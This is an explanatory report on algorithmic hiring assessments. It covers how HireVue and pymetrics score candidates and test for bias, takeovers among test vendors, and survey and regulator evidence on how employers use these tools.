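HireVue's software scores a transcript of each recorded interview, made with transcription software from an outside company, Rev.ai. HireVue describes the transcription software's accuracy as close to human on a variety of accents, but any word transcribed incorrectly is scored as if the candidate had said it.

The summary that HireVue (2022) published with the consultancy Best Practice AI describes the remaining steps. A language model converts the answer into numbers, as described above for written text. HireVue adapted publicly available models from Google's researchers for this. A regression then combines the numbers into a score for a competency. In its simplest form, a regression multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, much like the fit score, except that the computer finds the weights from examples.

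Those examples came from HireVue's expert interviewers, who had given more than 125,000 ratings to over 30,000 answers, or about four per answer. Using several raters evens out individual quirks, but it does not remove preferences they share. If most of them liked long, polished answers, the model would learn to score such answers higher.

The software is trained to predict an expert's rating of the answer. According to HireVue's *The science behind AI scored*, its scores correlate with human ratings at 0.77 on average, against a recommended minimum of 0.60, so they account for about 59% of the variation in the ratings. This is good evidence that the software can stand in for HireVue's raters, but it does not show whether their ratings predict performance at work. HireVue also mentions 1.5 million interview responses in the training data, but it counts the ratings only in tens of thousands,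 so most of these responses must be unrated. They were probably used to train the language model on how people talk in interviews.

The recruiter sees the candidates in tiers and in ranked order. A separate HireVue product, Interview Insights, uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to summarise the answers. If the employer uses questions from HireVue's own library, Claude also identifies specific behaviours that psychologists have defined for each competency, and uses them to write an explanation of the rating. A different model produces the rating, so the explanation may cite a good example of teamwork when the rating was based on something else in the answer.

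Some other video vendors assess personality. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) discusses Retorio and myInterview, which estimate the "Big Five" traits, a standard set in personality research that includes extraversion and conscientiousness. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting found that an applicant's clothes could change Retorio's result, and *MIT Technology Review* found that myInterview's result changed with the language of the interview. Clothes can't affect a model that receives only a transcript, but differences in language still could.

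### Why HireVue stopped analysing faces

HireVue's models used to analyse much more than words. An older HireVue help page describes an algorithm that analysed around 25,000 data points, including voice tone, facial expressions, eye movements and speech rate. It scored candidates on their similarity to an employer's top performers in the same position, as pymetrics did, whereas the current models are designed to match a rater's mark.

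The published figures don't make clear how much facial expressions affected a candidate's score. HireVue had said that they made up 10% to 30% of it, according to EPIC, a US privacy group that complained to federal regulators about the system. Elsewhere, HireVue called them a very small percentage of the characteristics that the model reviewed. In Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), the company's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

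These statements could all be true because they refer to different measures. Facial expressions might make up a fifth of a score and still add almost nothing to its accuracy if the candidate's words already provide the same information. A nervous candidate, for instance, may look tense and also give short, halting answers. If HireVue removes the facial data and retrains the model, the model can get most of that information from the words.

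HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021 (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). The company says in *Industry leadership* that language analysis had improved so much that nonverbal data no longer added significant predictive power. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, also cited people's concerns about bias, telling Fortune that the technology "wasn't worth the incremental value". An outside audit of HireVue's assessments came out at the same time as the announcement, but HireVue says it made the decision independently of the audit.

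HireVue dropped voice analysis later than facial analysis. WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that the company was still using intonation and behaviour, and EPIC (2021) objected that these raised similar problems of privacy and discrimination. HireVue's own argument seems to apply to intonation too, since it is also nonverbal. By March 2022 the company's published diagram showed the audio being transcribed and the transcript being scored, with no step for tone of voice.

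### AI interviewers

Early interview chatbots did little more than guide candidates through the steps of an interview. When HireVue sends candidates an interview by text message or WhatsApp, for example, an IBM program classifies each message by its apparent intention and guides the candidate to the next step. Programs like this choose from a fixed set of intentions and do not write their own questions.

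The AI interviewers of 2025 and 2026 use generative language models, which can write follow-up questions based on a candidate's answers. If the candidate says "we turned the project around", the software can ask what the candidate personally did. In a spoken interview, speech recognition turns the answer into text, the language model writes the next question, and a synthetic voice reads it out. HireVue (2026) launched its own voice-based AI Interviewer on 18 June 2026.

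Holding the conversation and scoring it are separate jobs. An employer can use the software only to conduct the interview and have a recruiter read the transcript. If the software does produce a score, it usually works from the transcript, in one of two ways:

- A specialised model predicts human ratings, like the one HireVue uses for recorded interviews. Its builders need many marked answers, but they can measure how well it agrees with the people who marked them.
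- A general language model, such as Claude or GPT, receives the transcript and a written list of criteria and judges how well the candidate met each one. The vendor can set this up for a new job in an afternoon, without any training examples.

HireVue says its specialised models, which it fine-tuned on interview answers, match expert ratings much more precisely than even the most powerful general language models. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and general models have been improving quickly. The interview will feel the same to the candidate with either kind of model, so an employer has to ask the vendor which kind it uses.

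Follow-up questions also make scores harder to compare. HireVue's models for recorded interviews score the answer to a specific question, which every candidate has answered. An AI interviewer may give one candidate a helpful prompt that another does not get. This can be fairer to people who start badly, but part of the difference between two candidates' scores may come from the questions they were asked.

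The results may also be harder to reproduce. A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same gameplay, so Bommasani and colleagues could run old gameplay through hundreds of models and see how each would have scored it. A generative model can word a question differently each time, and the candidate's later answers will depend on the wording. A researcher can rescore an old transcript, but can't find out how the interview would have gone with different follow-up questions.

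### What candidates can learn about their scores

The formats differ in what the software receives, what the score is supposed to match and how much a candidate can work out:

| Test | Input | Target variable or scoring standard | What the candidate can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | Ratings or choices between statements | Trait levels, combined by a formula for the job | Roughly which traits matter, but not their weights |
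| Situational judgment test | Chosen or ranked responses | Experts' judgments or the choices of better performers | Which responses look sensible |
| pymetrics games | Dozens of measurements of play | Resemblance to chosen employees | Very little |
| HireVue games | Measurements of play | Score on a conventional test | Perhaps which ability the game tests |
| HireVue recorded interview | Transcript | Experts' ratings of answers | The question, and probably the competency behind it |
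| AI interviewer | Transcript of a conversation | Human ratings or written criteria | The same, plus hints from the follow-up questions |

Pymetrics candidates could not explain their results even with a complete list of their own measurements, because the results also depend on how the employer's staff played. An applicant who pumped the balloons cautiously can't know whether the staff were even more cautious. In an AI interview, however, a candidate who is asked for more detail can guess that their first answer was too vague.

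When EPIC made its complaint, candidates for HireVue interviews could not see their scores or the factors behind them. HireVue has since published explainability statements, which describe the method in general but don't explain why a particular candidate received a particular score. The 2024 statement also explains how candidates can opt out of AI evaluation and remain in the hiring process.

### How HireVue and pymetrics remove bias

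Before a model scores real applicants, HireVue and pymetrics test it for adverse impact. Raghavan and colleagues found the method described on both companies' websites in 2019. The vendor runs the model on people of known sex and race and compares the groups' pass rates. If the impact ratio is below 0.8, the vendor removes inputs that are closely correlated with group membership, or reduces their weight, and tests the model again, repeating this until the model passes.

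HireVue has given the example of a model for technical support staff. The top performers tended to speak slowly, so the model rewarded slow speech. But men spoke slowly more often than women, which would have given men an advantage, so HireVue removed speaking speed from the inputs.

For this test, Pymetrics used a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 players from its database who had volunteered their sex and race, with an equal share from each demographic group. The software searched for the set of measurements that predicted best with the least bias, and checked the final model at both the 50th and the 70th percentile. If no model was both fair and accurate enough, the company could reconsider with the employer which employees to use as examples.

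Wilson and colleagues confirmed from the source code that the test worked as described and that the models did not use sex or race as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by tampering with the employees' data, and failed. Nothing in the software prevented a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the test and releasing a model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the researchers' university, and four of the paper's eight authors are pymetrics employees, though the auditors kept the final say over the text. The auditors did not examine whether the games measure what they are supposed to.

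A simpler way to equalise pass rates is to rank candidates only against their own group and take the top 10% of each. The US Employment Service did something similar with its General Aptitude Test Battery, a test from the 1940s, by reporting percentiles within each ethnic group. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986 as unequal treatment. A National Academy of Sciences study later recommended that it continue, but Congress banned it in 1991. The vendors' method avoids this unequal treatment because it uses sex and race only while building the model. The finished model treats two people with identical gameplay or answers the same way.

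Removing an input, the legal method, makes scores less accurate, though often only slightly. Scoring within groups keeps the order of candidates inside each group, but removing an input can change that order, because the input may have helped to distinguish strong from weak candidates of the same sex or race. In HireVue's example, speaking speed may have helped to identify strong candidates among women as well as among men.

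A HireVue patent that Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues examined builds fairness into the training itself. A model normally learns by making its total prediction error as small as possible. The patent adds up the error separately for each group, so that a large group does not dominate, and then adds a penalty:

total = error for group A + error for group B + … + penalty

The penalty is zero if the model meets the four-fifths rule and a fixed amount if it does not. Suppose one model has errors that add up to 10 but breaks the rule, while another has errors of 12 and complies. With a penalty of 5, the totals are 15 and 12, so training favours the second model. With a penalty of 1, they are 11 and 12, so training favours the first. The larger the penalty, the more accuracy the vendor will give up to meet the rule. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues warn that with many groups and many penalties, each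 term has less influence and the computer may fail to find a good solution.

HireVue's 2024 statement describes its models as "multipenalty optimized", which suggests the company now uses some form of this approach. Its *AI Readiness Guide* cites a paper by Rottman and colleagues in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* (2023) for the method. Penalties suit language models better than removing inputs one at a time. A person can understand "speaking speed" and decide to drop it, but the numbers a language model produces have no such labels, and information about a candidate's sex may be spread thinly across hundreds of them.

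The results of both approaches depend on who is in the test group. Pymetrics' bias group had equal numbers from each demographic group and came from many countries and industries, unlike the applicants for any one job. Some models that passed with this group still had an impact ratio below 0.8 at particular employers, so Pymetrics repeated the test on real applicants after launch. HireVue also monitors its models in use, but it can check for adverse impact at that stage only if the employer supplies the applicants' demographic data.

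## Company records: who owns the vendors, how they merged and what they charge

Harver, another test company, bought Pymetrics in August 2022. At least seven of the 18 vendors in Raghavan and colleagues' 2019 review, including Pymetrics, have been sold, two of them before the review. At first the buyers were mostly other test companies. Since 2025 they have mostly been makers of recruiting software, which add a test to a product that employers already use.

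### What became of the 18 vendors

| Vendor | Formats in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Good&Co | Questions | StepStone bought it in 2016 |
| Koru | Questions | Capp & Co. bought its hiring software in January 2019 |
| LaunchPad Recruits | Questions, video | OutMatch bought it in September 2020 |
| Harver | Games, questions | OutMatch bought it in May 2021 and took its name |
| pymetrics | Games | Harver bought it in August 2022 |
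| myInterview | Video | Radancy bought it in September 2025 |
| Plum.io | Questions, games | Phenom bought it in April 2026 |
| PredictiveHire | Questions | Changed its name to Sapia in April 2022, now Sapia.ai |
| HireVue | Games, questions, video | Keeps its name; the investment firm Carlyle owns it |
| Knockri | Video | Keeps its name |
| 8 and Above, ActiView, Assessment Innovation, impress.ai, Scoutible, Teamscope, ThriveMap, Yobs | Various | Unclear |

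Some of the last eight may well still be in business. They were small in 2019. None was known to have raised more than $6.5 million, and five had ten employees or fewer. Companies of that size can be sold or shut down without press coverage, so the count of seven sales is a minimum.

A list of vendors compiled from websites can go out of date before publication, as happened with Koru. The company started in 2014 by training students for work and turned to hiring software in 2016. In January 2019 it split in two and sold both halves on undisclosed terms, according to EdSurge's *Predictive Hiring Company Koru Splits in Two and Sells* (2019). GeekWire reported that the hiring software went to Capp & Co., a London company that assesses job candidates. Capp has since renamed itself Cappfinity. Three months after the sale, the review still listed Koru as a company in Washington state with 11 to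 50 employees. By then StepStone, a large European operator of job boards, had owned Good&Co for about three years, according to Recruiter's *StepStone launches Good&Co in UK* (2018).

The 2019 review classed PredictiveHire as a questionnaire vendor. The company now interviews candidates by chat and is called Sapia, a name it explained as a combination of Homo sapiens and AI (Sapia, 2022). In November 2022 it raised $17 million in a round led by Macquarie Capital and W23, part of the retailer Woolworths Group, according to its press page, *Sapia.ai in the media*. Its latest product, Tia, is an assistant that answers recruiters' questions from candidates' earlier AI interviews (Lagonsin, 2026, *Sapia.ai launches Tia to tap hiring data for teams*).

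Knockri still offers structured interviews under its own name, according to its entry on the website of IBM.

### How test companies merged with each other

Test publishers were merging before any company on the 2019 list was well known. In 2011, two of the largest, SHL and PreVisor, merged. Josh Bersin's *SHL and Previsor Merge* put their joint revenue at more than $200 million, in a field where few companies had passed $75 million. SHL was best known in Europe and Australia, and PreVisor, which had itself been formed from several test companies, gave it a stronger business in the United States. The merged company had more than 1,000 validated tests and could supply a multinational with tests for employees in 50 countries.

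OutMatch, based in Dallas, followed a similar course a decade later. It made six purchases between 2017 and 2020, including LaunchPad, whose automation software OutMatch (2020) planned to combine with its own tests. It then bought Harver in May 2021 and took its name that November. By then the company had 250 employees in six offices and two investment firms as backers, Rubicon Technology Partners and Camden Partners, according to HR Dive (2021).

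Harver (2022) announced its purchase of pymetrics and presented the pymetrics games as an addition to its conventional tests. ETS, a publisher of educational tests, had earlier invested in pymetrics. Three of the 18 vendors of 2019 now form a single company that sells questionnaires, video interviews and games. In 2019 only HireVue offered all three.

HireVue has also grown by buying other companies. In May 2023 it bought Modern Hire, a rival that sold interviews and tests. This was HireVue's sixth acquisition, according to the trade publication UNLEASH, and it brought in a team of 50 psychologists and data scientists. Together the two companies had 1,150 customers, including more than half of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue. Both belonged to private equity firms, which buy companies to resell them at a profit. William Blair's *Modern and HireVue Transaction*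 (2023), a notice from the bank that advised Modern Hire, names the owners as Carlyle for HireVue and the Riverside Company for Modern Hire.

HireVue next acquired an AI interviewer, which it did not yet have. On 10 March 2026 Hirevue (2026), as the company now spells its name, announced that it had acquired the software behind the start-up Hireguide and taken on its team. HireVue launched its voice-based AI Interviewer on 18 June.

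### Recruiting-software companies buy tests

Large employers manage hiring in an applicant tracking system, a database that records every application and the stage it has reached. The companies that sell these systems, or wider suites of personnel software, used to leave tests to specialist companies. StepStone was early to buy such specialists. It had already bought Good&Co when it bought Cammio, a Dutch video interview company, in May 2020, after the pandemic had moved recruitment online (Consultancy.eu's *Hogenhouck advises Cammio on its sale to StepStone* (2020)).

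The pace picked up in 2025. The analyst firm Lighthouse Research & Advisory lists these among the year's deals:

- Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, bought Paradox, whose chatbot handles applicants for hourly jobs at employers such as McDonald's and 7-Eleven.
- SAP, a German maker of business software, bought SmartRecruiters, an applicant tracking system.
- Zoom bought BrightHire, and the recruiting-software group Employ bought Pillar. Both of the purchased companies analyse interviews that people conduct, so their products support recruiters and are not tests in the sense used here.

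Workday's purchase of Paradox may have included a personality test, because Paradox had earlier bought Traitify, which makes one. In September 2025 Radancy, another recruiting-software company, bought myInterview and added its video interviews to its suite, as UNLEASH's *Radancy expands agentic AI capabilities with myInterview acquisition* (2025) reported.

Phenom, a Philadelphia company with 1,600 employees, has gone furthest in assembling a range of tests. In February 2026 it bought Be Applied, the British platform that Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues had studied as an alternative to algorithmic scoring. In April it completed its purchase of Plum. BetaKit's *Plum acquired by US-based Phenom to reduce bad hires* reports that Plum had raised 19 million Canadian dollars in total and that neither company would disclose the price. Phenom's marketing director told BetaKit that the company now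 had "a full assessment stack".

*Phenom Acquires Plum To Validate the Durable Skills AI Can’t Replace* (Deal, 2026) gives examples of how Phenom means to combine its products. Software might phone a nurse and assess empathy along with clinical skills. An applicant for a hotel guest services manager job might deal with a simulated angry customer and take one of Plum's personality tests. A candidate for one job could therefore face several test formats, all from the company that also runs the application page.

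### New companies with AI interviewers

New companies entered the market with AI interviewers, and larger companies soon began buying these newcomers. HireVue acquired Hireguide's technology. In October 2026 Dayforce, a supplier of payroll and personnel software, agreed to buy Ribbon AI, a start-up whose AI interviewers it will build into its own recruiting products, according to *Dayforce to acquire Ribbon AI to bolster AI recruitment capabilities* (Nichols, 2026). The private equity firm Thoma Bravo had just bought Dayforce for $12.3 billion. Lighthouse had predicted that more purchases would follow.

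Humanly, a start-up near Seattle, sells automated chat, screening and interviews to employers with many vacancies. In 2025 it bought Sprockets, Qualifi and HourWork, and in 2026 it bought Anthill, which helps employers keep in touch with their staff, and CareerArc, which advertises jobs on social media. Stan (2026), in *Humanly acquires CareerArc, adding recruitment marketing to its AI hiring tools*, notes that Humanly has only 50 employees. CareerArc had 13, nine of whom are moving to Humanly. These purchases are much smaller than Workday's, but Humanly also aims to sell employers tools for several stages of hiring together.

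### Who sells which format now

| Group | Examples | What they sell |
|---|---|---|
| Older test publishers | SHL, Talogy | Personality and skills tests, work simulations |
| Interview platforms | HireVue, Knockri | Recorded interviews; HireVue also sells questions, games and an AI interviewer |
| Game specialists | pymetrics, now part of Harver | Games; Harver also sells questions and video interviews |
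| Recruiting-software suites | Phenom, Workday, Radancy | Tests and interviews alongside the software that manages applications |
| AI interview start-ups | Sapia.ai, Humanly, Ribbon AI | Chat or voice interviews |

The groups overlap more each year, and vendors that specialize in games have almost disappeared. Only two vendors in the 2019 review, pymetrics and Scoutible, sold nothing but games. Harver now owns pymetrics, and it is unclear what became of Scoutible. Employers can still buy games, but from a company that also sells questionnaires.

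The older publishers have been slower to buy AI companies and sometimes work with them instead. In July 2026 Talogy (2026), whose history goes back more than 75 years, announced a partnership with Symulate, a company that builds AI-driven simulations of work situations. A partnership costs less than a purchase, and Talogy can end it if the simulations disappoint.

Many suite makers also resell tests they do not own. SAP's online store, for example, has a page titled *Skills-based hiring and promotions* that offers Knockri as an add-on to SAP's recruiting software. An employer can find a test there without dealing with the vendor's sales staff, and may think of it as SAP's product.

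### Prices and customer numbers

Current prices are hard to find. In 2019 almost all of the 18 vendors invited visitors to request a demonstration, and myInterview still does. The clearest published range is from 2011, when Bersin wrote that a test typically cost a large company $10 to $100 or more each time a candidate took it, and that vendors usually sold consulting along with it.

At those prices, an employer's total cost depends heavily on when in the hiring process it uses a test. Screening 100 applicants for a job would cost $1,000 with a $10 test and $10,000 with a $100 test. If the employer first cut the pool to ten people, the $100 test would also cost $1,000. Charging per use encourages employers to test fewer people, whereas under a flat annual fee an extra candidate costs them nothing. Vendors can afford to offer flat fees because scoring a recorded interview with software costs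 very little, but it is unclear from the company announcements how many do.

Customer numbers are easier to come by, though all of these come from the companies:

| Company | Customers | Use | Date of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue | Over 1,150, including over 60% of the Fortune 100 | 180 million assessments, 80 million video interviews | March 2026 |
| Harver | More than 1,300 | Over 100 million candidates | July 2025 |
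| myInterview | Over 10,000 brands | Not given | Undated |
| Humanly | More than 120 | Not given | October 2026 |

The vendors' customer counts can't be compared directly. Harver said in July 2025 that it "has helped" 1,300 customers, which would include former ones. MyInterview had no more than ten employees in 2019, so its 10,000 brands probably include many small businesses that pay little or nothing. One customer with 50,000 applicants a year may be worth more to a vendor than hundreds of such businesses.

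HireVue gave the same total of 1,150 customers in 2023 and in 2026, so either gains and losses have cancelled out or nobody has updated the figure. In its 2025 explainability statement, it reported over 200 million assessments and more than 40 million video interviews. The March 2026 announcement gave fewer assessments and twice as many interviews. A running total cannot fall, so the company must have changed its definitions or made a mistake in one of the documents.

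The claim about the Fortune 100 is also weaker than it sounds, because a large company can use one vendor for graduates and another for warehouse staff. FedEx is a named customer of both HireVue and Paradox, and McDonald's is a named customer of both Harver and Paradox. Three vendors could each truthfully claim 60% of the Fortune 100 as customers. HireVue also sells scheduling and live video calls, so a customer on its list may not use its scores.

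There is even less information on revenue. GetLatka's *How Sapia Grew to $6 Million Revenue with AI-Driven Recruitment*, a profile on a website about software companies, is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a well-known independent vendor may be small.

### Why the companies merge

Developing and validating a test costs roughly the same whether a thousand people take it or a million. A $200,000 study, for example, would cost $200 per candidate if 1,000 people took the test, which is more than most employers would pay for it, but 20 cents per candidate if a million did. A vendor with many customers can therefore afford better research and still charge less, and a small vendor has good reason to sell itself to a company that already has the customers. Deal gives the cost of development and validation as one reason personality tests have not spread further.

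A vendor that builds custom tests incurs some of the development cost again with each new customer. Pymetrics needed at least 50 strong performers in a job before it could build a model, so it could not build one for accountants at a firm that employed only a dozen. The employer also needs enough staff to find out whether the test works. With 50 employees in a study, the correlation between scores and performance has to reach about 0.28 to meet the Guidelines' one-in-twenty standard. With 500 employees, about 0.09 is enough. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study of 50 will usually miss it, while a study of 500 will almost always detect it. Vendors of custom tests therefore depend on a limited number of large employers.

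Vendors also have to connect their tests to employers' applicant tracking systems. Without that connection, recruiters have to copy scores from one program to another and candidates need another login. Deal points out that some candidates give up when asked to log in again. By 2021, Harver had built connections to over 30 tracking and personnel systems. A start-up has to do the same work before it can sell to the same employers, unless the owner of one of those systems buys it.

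Once a test is connected, replacing it is costly. The employer has to set up a new connection, retrain recruiters and, for a custom test, collect new data from its staff. Scores from the old and new tests may not be comparable. Sapia.ai's new assistant could make switching harder, since an employer that leaves might lose the use of its past interviews.

A vendor that depends on another company's system runs a risk too. Knockri's add-on works with SuccessFactors Recruiting, the older SAP product. According to Lighthouse, SAP is moving that product's customers to SmartRecruiters, so Knockri may have to build a new connection to keep them. Sapia.ai has been in SmartRecruiters' marketplace since 2022.

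Employers also find it hard to tell a good test from a bad one. They see how the people they hired turned out, often a year or more later, but never how the rejected candidates would have done. Phenom advertises Plum's predictions as four times as accurate as CV screening, without explaining how either was measured. Bersin, who was enthusiastic about testing in general, thought there was still a lot of "snake oil" on sale. Buyers who cannot judge quality tend to rely on a familiar name or a list of famous customers. This favours large vendors whether or not their tests are better, and it lets vendors of software suites sell an average test to employers who already trust their other software.

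The companies talk more about fraud and AI-written applications. HireVue says AI-written applications have increased the number employers must handle and made CVs less informative. Phenom's customers report a rise of 50% to 200% in "poser candidates" over a year, and the company cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that a quarter of candidate profiles will be fake by 2028. The problem is plausible, but both companies sell products to address it, and the forecast doesn't show how many profiles are fake today.

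Private equity also contributes to mergers, because firms often buy one company in a field and then have it buy smaller ones, which it can run with fewer staff. OutMatch, HireVue and Dayforce all made acquisitions while owned or backed by private equity firms.

These explanations are hard to separate because none of the companies has published what it saves by merging. The connection to recruiting software looks like the strongest explanation for the deals since 2025. Workday, Radancy and Phenom already had relationships with employers and the application pages. Buying a test company gave them tests to sell through both, and gave the test company customers it could not easily have reached alone.

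### Consolidation without proof of concentration

Consolidation (companies combining) can happen without concentration (a few sellers making most of the sales) if there are many acquirers or new companies keep entering. The deals so far fit that description fairly well. The ten vendors of 2019 whose fate is known, or their products, ended up with eight different owners. Only Harver brought several of them together. StepStone, Capp, Radancy and Phenom each took one, while HireVue, Sapia.ai and Knockri carried on under their own names or new ones. Meanwhile, Hireguide, Ribbon AI and others entered with AI interviewers.

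None of the company announcements includes a market share, and customer counts can't replace one. Calculating shares would require each seller's revenue from tests alone. Most of the specialists are private companies that don't publish that figure, and companies that sell software suites may include a test in the suite's price, so the test has no separate revenue.

Bersin estimated the world assessment market in 2011 at $1.5 billion to $2 billion, which would give the merged SHL and PreVisor, the world's largest seller, only 10% to 13% of it. But more than a third of his total was custom consulting, and the merged company's revenue also included consulting and other income, so this percentage is not a share of test sales alone. Analysts who produce such estimates usually sell research or advice to the industry, and they choose what to count as an assessment. Including interview software or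 job simulations could make the estimated market considerably larger even if test sales stayed the same.

The market may be more concentrated among very large American employers, many of which HireVue counts as customers, and in games, where Harver owns the specialist that had raised the most money. If a few vendors dominate those segments, the same scoring system could reject an applicant at several employers. For smaller employers, the greater risk is losing a product they chose. Lighthouse warns buyers that a larger platform may acquire their preferred vendor and develop its product in a way that doesn't suit them.

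## Surveys and regulators' inquiries: which formats employers use

About half of the employers that recruit students in Britain use recorded video interviews, and similar numbers use situational judgment tests and questionnaires about behaviour or values. Only 15% use games. These figures come from *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025), a survey for the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), whose members hire graduates, school leavers and interns. Lai and Hooley also asked who evaluates the results, which vendors' customer lists don't show, and found that most employers who record interviews have people watch them.

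### What British employers use, and who does the scoring

The survey covers the 2024–25 recruitment season. The 155 employers that responded made over 31,000 hires from more than 1.8 million applications, and 124 of them answered the question about selection methods. The last four columns of the table are percentages of the employers that use the format.

| Format | Employers using it | Fixed rules only | AI only | Software and people | People only |
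|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded video interview | 52% | 3% | 3% | 21% | 73% |
| Behaviour, preference or values questionnaire | 51% | 20% | 7% | 30% | 43% |
| Situational judgment test | 48% | 53% | 7% | 16% | 25% |
| Numerical reasoning test | 40% | 57% | 0% | 19% | 24% |
| Game-based assessment | 15% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 50% |

A "fixed rules" system uses preset benchmarks, such as a pass mark. Lai and Hooley defined AI as software that has learned from data to rank candidates or make recommendations, and gave video interview analysis as an example.

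Only 27% of the employers that record interviews use software to help evaluate them, so a British student's recorded interview will probably be watched by a person. Those employers make up about 14% of all the employers surveyed (0.52 × 0.27).

About 15% of the surveyed employers use games, and 15% of those leave the evaluation entirely to AI. These percentages are consistent with about 20 employers using games and three of them relying on AI alone. Those three are about 2% of the sample, so the report summary's figure of 15% for AI adoption in games is easy to misread.

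Some of the answers about games are also hard to take literally. Half of the employers that use games reported that only people do the evaluating, but recruiters don't score hundreds of taps by hand. These employers probably meant that a person decides what to do with the result. Others may have reported fixed rules because they see only a pass mark and don't know that the vendor's model was trained on employees' gameplay.

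Questionnaires and situational tests usually come before recorded interviews. In the first round of assessment, 36% of employers use a behaviour or values questionnaire and 31% use a situational test. Recorded interviews are most common in the second round, where 35% of employers use them. At least three-quarters of employers meet candidates in person before hiring them, so the tests mostly determine who reaches that meeting.

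The ISE's members are not typical employers. Those surveyed hired an average of about 200 people each, and they recruit people with little work history, whose CVs are less useful. The survey also counts each employer once, whether it tests 500 candidates or 50,000, so it does not measure how many candidates take each kind of test.

Video interviews were already common before the pandemic. The Journal's *Automated interviews and psychometric testing* (2019) reported on a survey of Irish graduate employers in which 37% used video interviews to screen candidates, a share that had risen four years in a row. In the same survey, 42% used online ability tests and 39% used psychometric tests.

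Cheating may change which formats employers choose. In the 2025 survey, 61% of employers reported that candidates had used AI during interviews without permission, and a third were redesigning their selection processes because of generative AI. By 2026, 92% had suspected or confirmed some misconduct, up from 78% in 2024 (ISE, 2026). The most common forms were unauthorised AI use in interviews and in online assessments, which candidates complete unsupervised or through a screen.

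### Why estimates of AI use run from 12% to over 90%

The test publisher SHL surveyed 1,600 HR professionals and found that 12% used AI-based assessments in hiring. SHRM, which reported the result, described the survey only as recent. Another often repeated claim is that over 90% of US employers screen applicants by algorithm. A figure that high most likely counts every employer whose applicant tracking system can filter or rank applications, even by a fixed question about a driving licence, so it is not a reliable estimate of how many employers use algorithmic tests.

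More than 90% of surveyed businesses use AI for some part of acquiring talent, according to WisBusiness' *ManpowerGroup report details AI use in talent acquisition, new challenges* (2026). This newer figure is broader still, because that use could be writing job advertisements. Fewer than 5% of the businesses reported "transformational" results.

One American survey shows how the measured use of hiring algorithms depends on which tools are counted, even among the same respondents. In *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, Liu, Eaton and colleagues surveyed 233 mostly medium-sized and large organisations between March and June 2023, asking which of 31 hiring tools that use AI each one had. About 62% had at least one. But the most common tools came from LinkedIn, Workday, ADP, ZipRecruiter, iCIMS and Greenhouse, which are better known for job advertisements and applicant tracking than for tests.

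The researchers then asked the organisations with a tool how often they used AI to score or rank candidates, and 46% answered "never". The other 54% are about a third of the full sample (0.62 × 0.54). Among those with a tool, 18% answered "always" or "often", which is about 11% of the full sample. A headline about these 233 organisations could therefore give 62%, 33% or 11%, and the lowest figure is close to SHL's result.

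| Survey | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ManpowerGroup, 2026 | Any AI in acquiring talent | Over 90% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | At least one of 31 tools | 62% |
| The same | AI scores or ranks candidates, even rarely | About 33% |
| SHL, undated | AI-based assessments in hiring | 12% |
| The same as the second row | AI scores or ranks candidates often or always | About 11% |

Surveys by other companies in the industry widen the range of estimates. The recruiting-software company iCIMS and Aptitude Research surveyed 400 American heads of recruitment for a study published in April 2026. According to TechIntelPro's *ICIMS & Aptitude Research* (2026), 69% used AI in some capacity but only 18% had integrated it broadly. *AI in the Workplace*, by the test seller Clevry, draws on a survey of 382 HR and talent professionals. Half of them thought that AI was involved in scoring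 and interpreting assessments, four times SHL's figure. But Clevry asked about perceptions, and an HR manager may well call any automatic score "AI".

SHL's 12% may understate how many employers use algorithmic tests. Software can score a personality questionnaire with a formula that psychologists wrote. An employer that buys such a questionnaire could truthfully answer that it does not use an AI-based assessment, even though an algorithm scores its candidates.

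Changes in a survey's wording can also create false trends. An earlier ISE survey, reported by HRreview, found that 28% of employers used AI in recruitment, up from 9% in 2022. In 2025 the ISE began to separate AI from other automation, and no more than 15% of the employers using any given format relied on AI alone. This does not necessarily mean that employers gave up AI, because the newer question is narrower and some of the employers that combine software with people may also use AI.

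A headline figure can also mislead when it omits the group it describes. In October 2026 the Singapore National Employers Federation found that nearly half of the employers *that use AI in HR* use it for recruitment (Salim, 2026, *Nearly half of S’pore employers who use AI in HR do so*). The article's summary for search engines gave the figure as nearly half of all Singapore employers. If 40% of employers used AI in HR, the share of all employers using it for recruitment would be below 20%.

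### The Information Commissioner's audits of providers

Between August 2023 and May 2024, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools. Its auditors interviewed technical staff and read policies and design documents, which makes the findings stronger evidence than survey answers. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) covers games, psychometric tests, software that scores interview transcripts and software that infers personality from video interviews. It also covers products that search for candidates or score CVs, and does not separate the findings by format. The audits excluded emotion detection and generative AI.

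Most providers had tested accuracy before launch, but each set its own standard. Accuracy here means how well the tool's output agrees with the result the provider expected, such as a human grade, not how well it predicts job performance. Some providers used only data points that correlated almost perfectly with the expected result, while others accepted a slight correlation. One had made no formal test and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". The ICO was fairly lenient about this because the tool gave only indicative grades and recruiters corrected them, but it said such a standard would usually be unlawful if the software made decisions by itself.

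Many providers tested for bias with the four-fifths rule, a sign that American ideas of discrimination have reached Britain, as Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues feared.

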